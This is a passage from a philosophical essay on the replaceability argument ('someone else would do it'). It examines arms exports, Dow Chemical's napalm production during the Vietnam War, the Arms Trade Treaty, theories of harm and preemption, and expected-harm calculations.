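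The British government has also argued against withholding weapons parts because doing so would make too much difference. In September 2024 it suspended about 30 export licences for Israel because of a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment to break the laws of war. It exempted parts for the international F-35 supply pool because, it said, stopping them would disrupt the whole fleet and damage the security of Britain's allies. In June 2025 the High Court declined to overturn the exemption. The government's argument may be a good reason to keep supplying the parts, but it is the opposite of Hammond's because it assumes that nobody could readily replace them.

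### Christensen on arming oppressive regimes

In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen argues that people have a right to physical security, that states need weapons to protect it, and that some states cannot make their own. He therefore does not object to the arms trade as such. But he argues that the same right forbids selling weapons to governments that use them against innocent people, because the seller becomes complicit in what those governments do.

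Christensen then considers the reply that such governments will get weapons from somewhere, and that a liberal democracy is a better source because, for example, an authoritarian exporter might spend the proceeds on its own forces. His first answer is that competition makes weapons cheaper for the buyer, as in his Bahrain example, though he admits that it also reduces what authoritarian exporters earn. His second is that some sellers, especially the United States, offer better weapons than anyone else. His third is that a country that sells to a regime gives up any chance of persuading others not to, and can hardly impose sanctions on them for doing so.

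The embargoes support the second answer better than the third. South Africa could not find an equal substitute for the most advanced aircraft. But France did not join Britain and the United States in restricting sales until the Security Council made the embargo compulsory. Setting an example may be necessary for an agreement among suppliers, but it can take a long time to work.

In his later paper on selling arms and expressing harm, Christensen looks for an objection that would hold even if another seller supplied exactly the same weapons. He argues that a seller can harm a regime's victims by appearing not to care about them, which he calls an expressed harm. This harm depends on what the victims reasonably take the seller's attitude to be, so it can occur even if the seller privately made sure that the sale would change nothing.

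Britain and America cannot both sell the same consignment of tear gas, but both can offer to sell it. Each offer can be a fresh insult to people whom the prospective buyer mistreats, whoever gets the order. So can an invitation to an arms fair, and Britain has invited delegations from Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to its biennial fair in London. These insults add up, and because they make their victims worse off, even a consequentialist has to count them.

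This shows that refusing to sell rarely makes no difference at all, but the difference may be very small. Many victims never hear of a particular offer, and an invitation from an eighth government probably hurts less than one from the first. If the likely replacement would sell more dangerous weapons, avoiding an insult would be a poor reason to let it make the sale. Christensen says that benefits could outweigh expressed harm. He also thinks that a seller might avoid this harm by sharing the profits with the victims. Britain could have given Hong Kong's democracy movement a large part of what it earned from the tear gas, though he doubts that any government would do this.

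### Keeping influence over the buyer

Johnson told the Commons that stopping sales would also destroy Britain's "moderating diplomatic and political influence" over the war. He pointed out that Britain had pressed for an investigation of the funeral hall attack, and that Saudi Arabia had promised to review its rules of engagement.

Johnson's claim that rivals would rapidly replace British weapons fits badly with his claim that selling them gives Britain influence over Saudi Arabia. A threat to withhold weapons gives Britain much power only if they are hard to replace, and in that case refusing to sell them would make a difference. Johnson could reply that influence comes from goodwill and regular contact between officers rather than threats. That is possible, but a supplier that keeps selling whatever the buyer does teaches the buyer that it can ignore complaints. Christensen similarly writes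 that arms transfers counteract the seller's verbal appeals for better treatment of civilians.

Christensen accepts that a regime might improve its conduct in return for weapons, but he dismisses this argument from influence, saying that governments have many other things to offer and that weapons are among the least suitable. He probably dismisses it too quickly, because an oppressive government may want weapons more than anything else on offer. A seller that relies on this argument should be able to say what it has asked for, what it will do if the buyer refuses, and what it has obtained so far.

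### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014, does not mention whether another country would make the sale if the exporting state refused. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse the export if there is an "overriding" risk of such violations that other measures can't reduce enough.

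These tests concern what the buyer might do with the exporter's weapons, regardless of whether the buyer could do the same with another supplier's. In that respect the treaty rejects premise 3, since it can require a government to refuse a sale even when refusing wouldn't change the outcome. But Article 7 also requires the exporter to consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and a government could argue that its sale promotes peace by keeping out a worse supplier. The treaty also doesn't define "overriding", which leaves governments a good deal of discretion.

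Britain's licensing rules include a similar test of whether there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the weapons in a serious violation of humanitarian law. Al-Bab (2016) observed that Johnson's remarks about other suppliers were a change of approach, because the government had until then insisted that the Saudi sales passed this test. Johnson restated the test in the same speech, but his point about rival suppliers had no bearing on whether the sales met it.

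A treaty can also make premise 1 less likely to be true by binding rival suppliers. The Arms Trade Treaty does this only in part. China joined in 2020, but Russia has never signed, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. The European Union has a more direct rule. If one member has refused a licence in the past three years, another member must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The second member may still go ahead, but it must explain its decision.

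## Dow Chemical and napalm

Governments that export arms can at least ask one another to hold back, but a company that makes weapons for its own government has a single buyer, which decides how much to buy and can turn to any firm able to make them. The best-known example is Dow Chemical, which made napalm for American forces in Vietnam from 1966 to 1969.

Napalm is petrol thickened into a jelly that sticks to whatever it lands on and keeps burning. Chemists at Harvard developed it in 1942, and the United States used it against Japan and in Korea. By 1965 the Air Force wanted a new formula, napalm B, which burned hotter and stuck better. It was half polystyrene, a common plastic, and half petrol and benzene. The Pentagon asked for bids from the 17 American companies that made polystyrene, as Propes recounts in *Napalm Burned at City Hall*.

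The historian Robert Neer writes in HistoryNet that in July 1965 United Technology Center (UTC), a Californian subsidiary of United Aircraft, won an $11 million order for 100 million pounds of napalm. The runners-up, Dow and Witco Chemical, each received a contract worth up to $5 million for at least 25 million pounds. Dow set up a mixing line with ten workers at its factory in Torrance, near Los Angeles. According to *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016), none of the three men who ran Dow knew about the operation when the protests started.

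Pickets appeared at the Torrance plant and at Dow's New York offices in May 1966. The protests then spread to universities, where Dow was recruiting graduates. In October 1967 a demonstration at the University of Wisconsin turned into a riot that injured at least 65 people, and the following week about 250 Harvard students shut a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. Time's *Ire Against Fire*, published that November, argued that the students had picked the wrong target. Dow had sold the government about $5.2 million of napalm so far that year, about 0.5 per cent of its sales, while Lockheed had sold the Defense Department $1.5 billion of equipment the year before.

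Dow's directors spent two days of a 1967 board meeting discussing whether to stop making napalm. Dow's president, H. D. Doan, later recalled that by the end of the first day three or four of them seemed ready to oppose it. The next morning each of them came to his office and told him Dow should continue.

### Who else made it

UTC's napalm plant closed in early 1967 after local protests, according to NARMIC's *Weapons for Counterinsurgency* (1970), a handbook for activists written by a Quaker research project. By the end of that year Dow was the only producer. It lost the contract in 1969 to American Electric, a California company that had previously made only the containers. *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* (Newsreel, 1970) lists American Electric's contracts, including one in July 1969 for 4.5 million pounds of napalm and one in October for $9.2 million of filled firebombs.

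Neer's figures show no sign that the military ever ran short of napalm. American aircraft dropped perhaps 4,500 tons a month on Indochina in 1966, nearly 5,000 in 1967, after UTC had left, and about 5,900 in 1968. The monthly average then fell as the United States began to withdraw from the war. In April 1972, almost three years after American Electric took over, American forces used more napalm than ever before to stop a North Vietnamese offensive.

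Premise 1, that another will do the same, seems to have been true of napalm. Suppliers left twice. Dow met the demand the first time, and another company did the second time.

A napalm supplier was easy to replace partly because napalm was simple to make. American Electric only had to buy three common materials, mix them and fill its own containers. The Pentagon, unlike buyers of coal, also would not have ordered less napalm if the price had risen by any plausible amount. Five thousand tons cost it at most about $2 million at the prices in the 1965 contracts, while the war was costing around $2 billion a month.

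### Dow's defence

Dow hardly relied on the replaceability argument. The clearest statement of it came from students who opposed the war. After the Harvard sit-in, 14 editors of the student newspaper dissented from its editorial supporting the demonstration. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Wrong Way to Peace* (1967), they called the protest irrelevant because, if Dow refused to make napalm, there were "dozens of companies that would vie for the government contract". They argued that the protest would achieve nothing, which does not imply that Dow was right to make napalm.

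Dow's own defence was mostly about duty. In August 1966 it announced that "simple good citizenship" required it to supply the military with what it needed, whenever Dow was able to and the government had chosen it as a supplier. The company added that it was a supplier, not a policymaker, and should not try to decide military strategy. That sounded like a refusal to take any responsibility for how the military used napalm.

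Doan gave a fuller defence in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, a statement in the company's magazine in late 1967. He argued that American soldiers were in Vietnam, whatever one thought of the war, and needed weapons to defend themselves. He said Dow had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He described the government's leaders as honest men trying to solve very hard problems, and said military officials had assured the company that they took care to avoid hurting civilians. He wrote that Dow would stop supporting the government if despots ever took it over, and that it was willing to stand judgment if history proved the company wrong.

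Doan came closest to the replaceability argument when he quoted a letter from a soldier, who wrote that the war would not end if companies like Dow refused to make napalm. That is a claim about the war rather than about other suppliers, and Doan drew no conclusion from it. In the same statement he mentioned that Dow was the only producer at the time, which would have weakened any argument that refusing would change nothing.

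Dow's lawyers tried a different claim in January 1969, when some shareholders wanted to bar the company from selling napalm without reasonable assurance that the buyer would not use it on people. The lawyers argued that such a limit might not work, because the government could order Dow to make napalm anyway, and the limit might then conflict with the Defense Production Act of 1950. On this view, the government would get its napalm even if Dow was unwilling to make it. Being forced to do something can be a good excuse, but Dow had chosen to bid when the government invited it to. The shareholders replied in February that any such change to the company's charter would be subject to the Act, and Dow had no answer. When Dow lost the contract later that year, the government found another supplier rather than compelling Dow to continue.

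Dow said that napalm brought in very little money and that it was acting on principle. It did not claim that refusing the work would ruin it, whereas UTC's executives had told protesters in January 1966 that they would have to work on napalm just to stay in business. Contakes and Jashinsky note that Dow's sales figures may understate how much napalm contributed to its profits, but napalm was clearly a small part of the business of a company that sold more than 800 products.

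The appeal to duty needs a different answer from the replaceability argument. A critic can answer "another company would do it" by showing that no other company would, or that doing it is wrong even if one would. Neither reply works against Doan, who thought that making napalm was right and would presumably have thought so even if nobody else could make it. A critic of Doan has to argue that the war was unjust, that the military was using napalm in ways that no duty to one's country could justify, or that citizens have no duty to make whatever their government wants to buy.

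Dow's version of the duty was certainly too strong. Sixteen other companies made polystyrene, and hardly anyone would call them bad citizens for not making napalm. Dow could reply that its duty arose only because the government had chosen it. But the government chose Dow because Dow had bid for the contract, so the reply explains why Dow should honour that contract but not why it should seek another.

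### The comparison with German suppliers

Protesters compared Dow with the German companies that had supplied the Nazis, and one slogan ran "Nazi Ovens in 44, Napalm in 66". George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate who was suing Dow, made a more careful version of the comparison in The New York Review of Books in July 1970. It relied on the principle, established at the Nuremberg trials, that obeying a government's orders does not remove responsibility for a war crime. Wald argued that if a soldier must refuse a criminal order in the middle of a battle, a company has much less excuse, because it is under no military discipline and an order for its products is only a chance to make money.

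Doan rejected the comparison because the American government, unlike Hitler's, was elected and answered to the people. That is a good reason for a company to give its government the benefit of the doubt about whether to fight a war, but a much weaker reason to trust how it fights, since an elected government can also burn villages. Doan relied on a letter from Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, which denied that American forces used napalm indiscriminately. But McNamara also passed on a general's remark that precautions were as careful as possible "without hamstringing our military operations". Contakes and Jashinsky argue that Dow should have asked more about the rules of engagement, which in some areas allowed American forces to target villagers who neither left nor drove out the guerrillas.

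The company also relied on doctors who had found few or no napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals. This was poor evidence, because people who died in their villages never reached a hospital. Herbert Needleman, a doctor who had visited the northern part of South Vietnam, told a congressional subcommittee in October 1967 that he had seen napalm burns in every surgical facility he visited there. More than one American military physician had told him that most victims died on the way. In 1969 Doan told protesters he would do all he could to get Dow out of the contract if they proved that the military was using napalm *primarily* on civilians. This was a real concession, but napalm could have killed a great many civilians without meeting his condition, as long as most of the dead were not civilians.

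One German supplier, Bruno Tesch, did use the replaceability argument. His firm sold the pesticide Zyklon B to the camps where the SS used it to murder prisoners. At his trial before a British military court in 1946, his lawyer argued that even if Tesch had known what the gas was for, he had acted under enormous pressure, and the SS would have achieved its aims by other means. The court's legal adviser told it to decide whether the gas had killed Allied nationals, whether Tesch's firm had supplied it and whether Tesch knew its purpose, but did not ask it to decide whether the SS could have bought the gas elsewhere. The court convicted Tesch and sentenced him to death.

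Contakes and Jashinsky rightly consider it unfair to compare Dow with Tesch. Nobody could reasonably think that murdering prisoners served a just cause, whereas napalm did sometimes save soldiers from being overrun. Dow also accepted responsibility for its decision and made some effort to learn how the military was using its product. Still, Tesch's case is a useful test of premise 3, that conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. His lawyer may well have been right that the SS would have found another way to kill the same people, but almost nobody thinks that this made the sales permissible.

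### The shareholders' case

In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, which had received a few Dow shares as a gift, asked the company to let shareholders vote on napalm. Its first proposal would have barred sales to any buyer who did not give reasonable assurance that napalm would not be used on people. A later version asked the directors to consider a ban on making napalm. Dow refused to put either to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such votes, took no action, and the committee went to court.

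In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the commission for a better explanation. The court took no position on whether Dow should make napalm, but it noted that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they continued "not because of business considerations, but in spite of them", since napalm earned little and was hurting the company's reputation and recruitment. The court reasoned that managers deserve freedom in day-to-day business but have no right to treat a large company as a "personal satrapy" for carrying out their own moral or political views. In its view, moral decisions of this kind belonged to shareholders at least as much as to managers.

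Dow had argued that its motives were principled to show that it was not profiting from the war. The court used the same statements to show that the decision was a free choice. This also matters for the replaceability argument, because people who use it often suggest that competition leaves them no choice, whereas Dow could have given up napalm at very little cost and possibly at a profit.

Dow then allowed the vote, and less than 3 per cent of voting shareholders supported the proposal. The U.S. Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 1972 because there was no longer a live dispute. The vote is weak evidence of what shareholders would have accepted during the protests, since Dow had stopped making napalm by the time they voted.

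### What a refusal might have changed

It is unclear whether Dow lost the 1969 contract on purpose. The company was rumoured to have deliberately bid too high, but Contakes and Jashinsky report that its official history contains no evidence of this. Propes thinks Dow gave the contract up because of bad publicity. Either way, the handover was orderly. A sudden refusal in late 1967, when nobody else was making napalm B, might have caused more trouble.

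A refusal by Dow would most likely have caused a delay. Dow won its first contract in July 1965 and began production in 1966, so a new supplier might have needed several months, though Witco had held a contract before and might have started sooner. Until then, the military could have used up its stocks or gone back to older kinds of napalm, which crews made by mixing petrol with a soap-based powder and which burned less fiercely and ignited less reliably. Some Vietnamese might have suffered less severe burns as a result, but some American soldiers might also have had less effective support.

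A refusal by Dow would probably not have made napalm much more expensive. American Electric's contract of July 1969 came to about 9 cents a pound, including loading the napalm into bomb cases, compared with 11 cents for UTC in 1965 and up to 20 for Dow. The comparison is rough because these contracts may have covered different materials, but the government doesn't seem to have paid more after losing Dow as a supplier. Dow was also a leading producer of polystyrene. If it had stopped mixing napalm but kept selling polystyrene to whoever took over, its refusal would have changed even less.

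Some protesters wanted to drive Dow out even though they accepted that another company would replace it. Quaker Action Group's *Nonviolent Program to Stop Napalm Production*, an internal memo from around the end of 1967, argued that forcing Dow out would inconvenience the government and set a precedent, so that the next company would worry less about saving face and give in a little more easily. The memo also predicted that Dow would stop as soon as napalm cost it money.

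Later events give this theory little support. Dow carried on for about two years after UTC's plant closed, and the boycott of Saran Wrap, its plastic food wrap, had no visible effect on its sales. When American Electric took over, protesters followed it to Long Beach, where one set fire to napalm in a roasting pan at a city council meeting. But Propes found little surviving record of these protests. Pushing Dow out may have made napalm harder to protest against, because students all over the country knew Dow and could refuse to work for it or buy its products, while few people had heard of American Electric.

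A public refusal, however, would have been different from quietly losing a bid. If Dow's directors had come out of their two-day meeting and announced that a large, conservative manufacturer could no longer justify making napalm, many people who ignored students might have listened. McNamara wrote to Doan personally to defend the weapon, which suggests that the government cared what Dow thought. The possible effect on public opinion may be the strongest reason to think that a refusal would have mattered, but it is mostly guesswork, because neither UTC nor Dow ever made such an announcement.

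### If Dow made no difference

If all these effects were negligible and another company would have made the same napalm at the same price within days, premises 1 and 2 would be true. Anyone who still thought Dow was wrong to make napalm would then have to reject premise 3, as many of the protesters evidently did. The Medical Committee wrote to Dow about "our company" and wanted it to have no part in burning people. It did not claim that its proposal would take napalm away from the Air Force. A consequentialist may see its position as a concern for moral purity that helps no one in Vietnam. Whether it is more than that depends on what is wrong with contributing to a harm that would happen anyway, a question for theories of complicity.

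The same supposition also weakens Dow's defence. If another company would have supplied the napalm, American soldiers would have had it anyway, so Doan could not say that refusing would leave them without a weapon they needed. He could still say that Dow ought to do its share, as a citizen ought to serve on a jury even though the court could easily find someone else. But that duty is much less urgent than protecting soldiers under fire, and a moral objection could more easily outweigh it.

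Wald asked why Dow had not kept the contract in 1969 out of good citizenship, given that the profit supposedly mattered so little. The obvious answer is that American Electric was willing to make the napalm, so Dow could stop without leaving the soldiers without it. With a few months' notice, Dow could probably have done the same in 1967.

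## Whether an act that changes nothing can do harm

Suppose another company would have made the same napalm within days if Dow had refused. It is then hard to say whether Dow harmed the people its napalm burned. The answer matters for premise 3, the principle that conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. People who reject this principle usually think that some acts wrong their victims whatever the overall outcome. Harming people is the most obvious way to wrong them, so if a replaceable supplier harms nobody, those who reject the principle need another objection to its conduct.

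The most widely discussed theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, favours the supplier. Hanna (2015) states in *Harm* that, on this account, an event harms someone overall if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest possible world is the one that otherwise differs least from ours. The account is simple and explains why death usually harms people even if the dead feel nothing, since they would otherwise have gone on living happily.

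The account runs into trouble with preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, uses the example of an assassin who kills a victim by poisoning his coffee. Suppose a backup is watching and will poison the coffee himself if the assassin loses his nerve. The assassin goes ahead, and the victim dies. Because the victim would have died anyway, the account implies that the assassin did not harm him. The backup did nothing, so he did not harm the victim either, and apparently nobody did. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the account, and perhaps even the idea of harm.

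### Repairs to the account

Some philosophers accept the verdict that the assassin does no harm. David Boonin imagines a police officer who is about to write a $25 parking ticket, but instead takes four quarters from the unlocked car and feeds the meter. The officer does not seem to harm the driver, because the ticket would have cost more. Critics reply that the officer could also have walked away, which would have saved the driver a dollar. This reply does not help with the assassin, because walking away would not have saved the victim. But the assassin could have warned the victim or restrained the backup. Likewise, a seller who can't protect anyone by quietly declining to sell may be able to do so by refusing publicly and campaigning for an embargo.

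Other repairs change the comparison. Hanna asks how the victim would have fared if the agent had not acted on the same underlying intention. Immerman defends the "worse than nothing" account, which compares the act with the agent doing nothing. These repairs work well when the agent would otherwise have done something worse. They are less useful when the backup is another person, because the victim would have died even if the assassin had done nothing.

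Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that several acts can harm someone together even if none does so alone, and Neil Feit has since developed the idea. If two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would be fatal, neither gunman makes the victim worse off, but together they do. This seems right for two companies that each sell a regime more than enough tear gas. It fits an idle backup less well, since only one person has poisoned anything. The two harmed the victim together only if the backup's readiness to kill counts as part of what did the harm. By the same reasoning, a rival that sold nothing would share in the harm from Britain's sales merely because it had been willing to sell.

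The main alternative is a causal account, on which an event harms people if it *causes* them to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares people's condition after the event with their condition before it. On this version the assassin harms his victim, because the victim was alive and the poison killed him, and the backup is irrelevant. One difficulty is that a thief who intercepts a cheque in the post surely harms the intended recipient, yet leaves her no poorer than before. Another is that it is unclear whether the dead are in any condition at all.

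A causal account also needs a test of causation that goes beyond whether the outcome would have happened anyway. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) examines one proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. The poison in the cup, the victim's drinking it and the lack of an antidote were together enough to kill him, but the other two conditions would not have been enough without the poison. The assassin therefore caused the death. The backup's poison belongs to no such set because it never existed.

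The test is harder to apply if the backup has also poured in a slower poison, which seems sufficient to kill the victim too. Wright answers that a slow poison kills only someone who is still alive when it takes effect, and this victim was already dead by then.

By this test, Dow was a cause of the burns no matter how easily the government could have replaced it. But the refinery that supplied the petrol was also a cause, and most of the many acts that count as causes under this test are not wrong.

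Gunnemyr argues that an act can make a bad outcome more *secure* even if the outcome would have happened anyway. If the assassin walks away, the backup might still drop the vial or have second thoughts, and the victim would live. Once the assassin has poisoned the cup, much more has to go differently for the victim to survive. Gunnemyr thinks the outcome itself therefore gives the assassin a reason to hold back. This is persuasive when the backup might really fail. If nothing could realistically stop the backup, it is hard to see why the extra security should matter much to the victim.

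Blame may not depend on the difference an act makes either. Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg argue in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023) that people are to blame for a bad outcome if they did not care enough about it and this lack of care caused it. If they are right, a rival's willingness to make the same sale does not excuse a seller who went ahead out of indifference to the victims.

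These repairs matter mainly to non-consequentialists. They let a critic say that Dow harmed people, and so apply a rule against harming. Consequentialists can ignore the debate because, as Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, they compare how the world would have gone under each of the agent's options, whether or not the agent "caused" anything in a narrower sense.

### Many small contributions

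People also say "it makes no difference" about acts that seem too small to matter. Glover separated this claim from "someone else will do it" in his 1975 essay, and most of the best-known replies concern small contributions.

He distinguished two kinds of threshold. An *absolute threshold* is a sharp line between outcomes, as in an election. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival with 999 loses just as completely as a rival with 10. A *discrimination threshold* is the smallest change that anyone can notice. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices, but the blackout is longer, and each extra heater lengthens it further.

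Glover held that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, not as zero. If a hundred such acts together make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of that harm. He called this the principle of divisibility and defended it with an example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they come back with scruples. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers lose their lunch again. If taking one bean from a plate does no harm, then none of the bandits did any harm on the second raid.

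Parfit developed the idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. The mistakes are crediting each contributor with an equal share of the total effect, ignoring what a set of acts does together, and ignoring small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects. In his best-known example, each of a thousand torturers at first has his own victim and turns up an electric current on that victim in a thousand tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which raises the current by one step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

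Kagan illustrates the problem with equal shares using a case in which five people together save 25 lives, though four people would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives, so the fifth would seem justified in staying to help, even though she wasn't needed and could have saved someone else, who then died. The same objection could undermine Glover's principle if it is applied where a threshold has already been passed.

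Kagan's own solution relies on expected value. He supposes that a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when total sales are just enough to trigger another order, which would cause 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for each one sold. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the harm larger in proportion.

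Kagan denies that the case of the torturers is any different. He argues that if someone asks a victim "Are you in pain?" after each increase in the current, the answer will be no at the start and yes at the end. It must therefore change at some step, and at that step the victim feels a difference. Each torturer risks being the one who causes that difference. Julia Nefsky, who replied to Kagan in 2011, thinks he has not ruled out cases in which no single step matters, because "in pain" is vague and a victim might change his answer between two states that feel the same.

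Mark Budolfson objects to the chicken calculation on the grounds that waste and spare stock in a long supply chain can absorb small changes in sales, so one shopper's chance of affecting production may be far below 1 in 25. If it were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall to a fortieth of a chicken, and the pleasure of eating a chicken might outweigh that. Kagan assumes that a shopper with no special information should treat every possible total as equally likely, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the business but less so for someone who knows how much slack it has. The objection has little force against large producers, because closing a coal mine removes too much supply for the market's spare stock to absorb.

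In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson argues that non-consequentialists have a problem here too, because a shopper does not cause cruelty in the way that an attacker causes an injury. He observes that people in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, but farmers there generally treat animals less harshly. He attributes the difference to producers and government policy. He proposes that people have stronger reasons to avoid an act the more *essential* harm is to it. If the idea extends to suppliers, then even when a rival is willing to take their place, they would have a strong reason not to make napalm, which is for burning things and people, and only a slight reason not to make polystyrene, which is mostly used for other purposes.

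### The weapons scientist

The examples of the beans and the torturers do not rebut the replaceability argument. If one bandit had stolen nothing, each villager would have had one more bean to eat. But if that bandit had been perfectly replaceable, another would have taken those beans instead.

Glover's example of replaceability is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but truthfully says that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Bernard Williams had earlier used a similar example, about a chemist, to raise questions about integrity. Glover did not apply the principle of divisibility to the scientist. He also rejected the question "What if everyone did that?" David Lyons had argued that a utilitarian who asks this must describe the act fully, which here means accepting a weapons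 job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise accept it*. If everyone did that, there would be no more weapons research than before.

Glover relied instead on the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job in his place might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job meaning to work as slowly as he could, he would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover admitted that such effects will not always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be right to take the job.

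Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. Refusals could spread in the same way if each made the next a little easier. Sales could also spread this way, as when Boeing's sale of aircraft to Canton stimulated orders from Nanking. Spirals give a consequentialist a good reason to care about acts that seem to change nothing, but Glover conceded that we often cannot say where one will begin or how fast it will grow.

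Kagan's argument applies only when the agent is uncertain. He imagines a shopper who knows that 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that the butcher reorders only at multiples of 25. A 67th purchase changes nothing, and Kagan accepts that consequentialism does not condemn it, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. The same is true of a supplier who *knows* that an identical rival will step in. Real suppliers rarely have that certainty, so his argument usually still counts against them.

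In a case devised by Felix Pinkert, Ann and Ben run factories that can pollute or produce cleanly. It is best if both produce cleanly and worst if only one does. Each is determined to pollute whatever the other does, and both know it. If only one stopped polluting, the outcome would be worse, so a consequentialist who judges each person's act separately finds no fault with either. Pinkert would add a requirement that people be *disposed* to respond in the best way to whatever others do. Both fail this requirement, because each would pollute even if the other produced cleanly.

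Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, think this asks too much, since time spent improving one's dispositions could often be spent doing good now. They ask instead how Ann and Ben became so determined to pollute. Each can cite the other's determination only if the other already had it. If neither has any other reason, their defences are circular. The same point applies to two arms sellers who each defend their willingness to sell by citing the other's.

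### Replaceability in choosing a career

MacAskill makes the most sustained philosophical case for counting it in an agent's favour that someone else would otherwise do the same work. He argues that it is often better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job and give the money away than to take a blameless job that pays less. In his example, Sophie plans to work for a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary. He says that if the people most threatened by climate change understood her plan, they would all ask her to take the job, because they might gain from her donations and would lose nothing.

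Taking a job that someone else would otherwise have done can change who is hurt. A wheat speculator who gives to charity will make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people, some of whom would otherwise have been fine. If she does less harm than her replacement would and does not intend it, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks her donations must do far more good than the harm she causes. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

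MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill stresses that Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. The example shows that it can be right to work inside a terrible system, but it shows little about whether replaceability alone justifies such work. Nobody would admire an owner who had run the same factories for the profit, even though he could have said just as truly that somebody else would run them if he didn't.

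In 2015, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill had helped to found, published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It apologised for having sometimes presented the idea in a misleadingly simple way, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It noted that an employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. Even if replacement halves the harm a person does, it added, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (MacAskill 2017) concluded that choosing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if its benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

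Comparing an agent with the next person in line also leaves out what that person would otherwise do. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect, because each replacement may leave a gap for someone else to fill. In the charity job, Sophie seemed to save only one more life a week than the next candidate would have. Suppose that candidate instead joins a second charity and saves eight lives a week, one more than the person he displaces would have saved. Sophie's difference is now two lives a week, and it may grow as the chain of replacements continues.

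A chain of replacements can make refusing a job in a harmful industry matter more than it seems to. If an engineer turns down a job at a missile company, the company may fill the post the same day by hiring someone from a competitor, which then has to hire too. If the chain ends in a post that nobody fills, the industry is short of one engineer, even though the refusal had no noticeable effect on the first company. If it ends with someone leaving a company that makes hospital equipment, some of the harm falls on patients. Companies form chains as well, since a manufacturer with no spare capacity can take over a rival's order only by turning down another.

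### Working out the difference

The formula H − pR is sensitive to p, the chance that the rival steps in. Suppose H, the agent's own harm, is 100 and p is 0.9. If R, the rival's harm, is also 100, refusing prevents 10 units of expected harm. If R is 120, refusing adds 8 units, because 0.9 × 120 is 108. The table shows how much expected harm refusing prevents under other assumptions, with negative values where it adds harm.

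| Harm the rival would do | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 16 | 4 | −8 | −20 |

An agent who says "my rival would be worse" therefore has to know p quite accurately. If the rival would do 120 in harm, refusing adds harm only when p is above about 83 per cent. Few people can tell an 80 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one, especially when their income depends on the answer.

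A delay before the rival starts can also change the result. Suppose the harm comes steadily and stops after ten years, perhaps because a war ends. The agent would do 10 units a year, or 100 in total. The rival would do 12 a year but needs a year to get started, so it would do 108 in total instead of 120. With p still at 0.9, the rival's expected harm is 97.2, so the agent's refusal prevents 2.8 units instead of adding 8.

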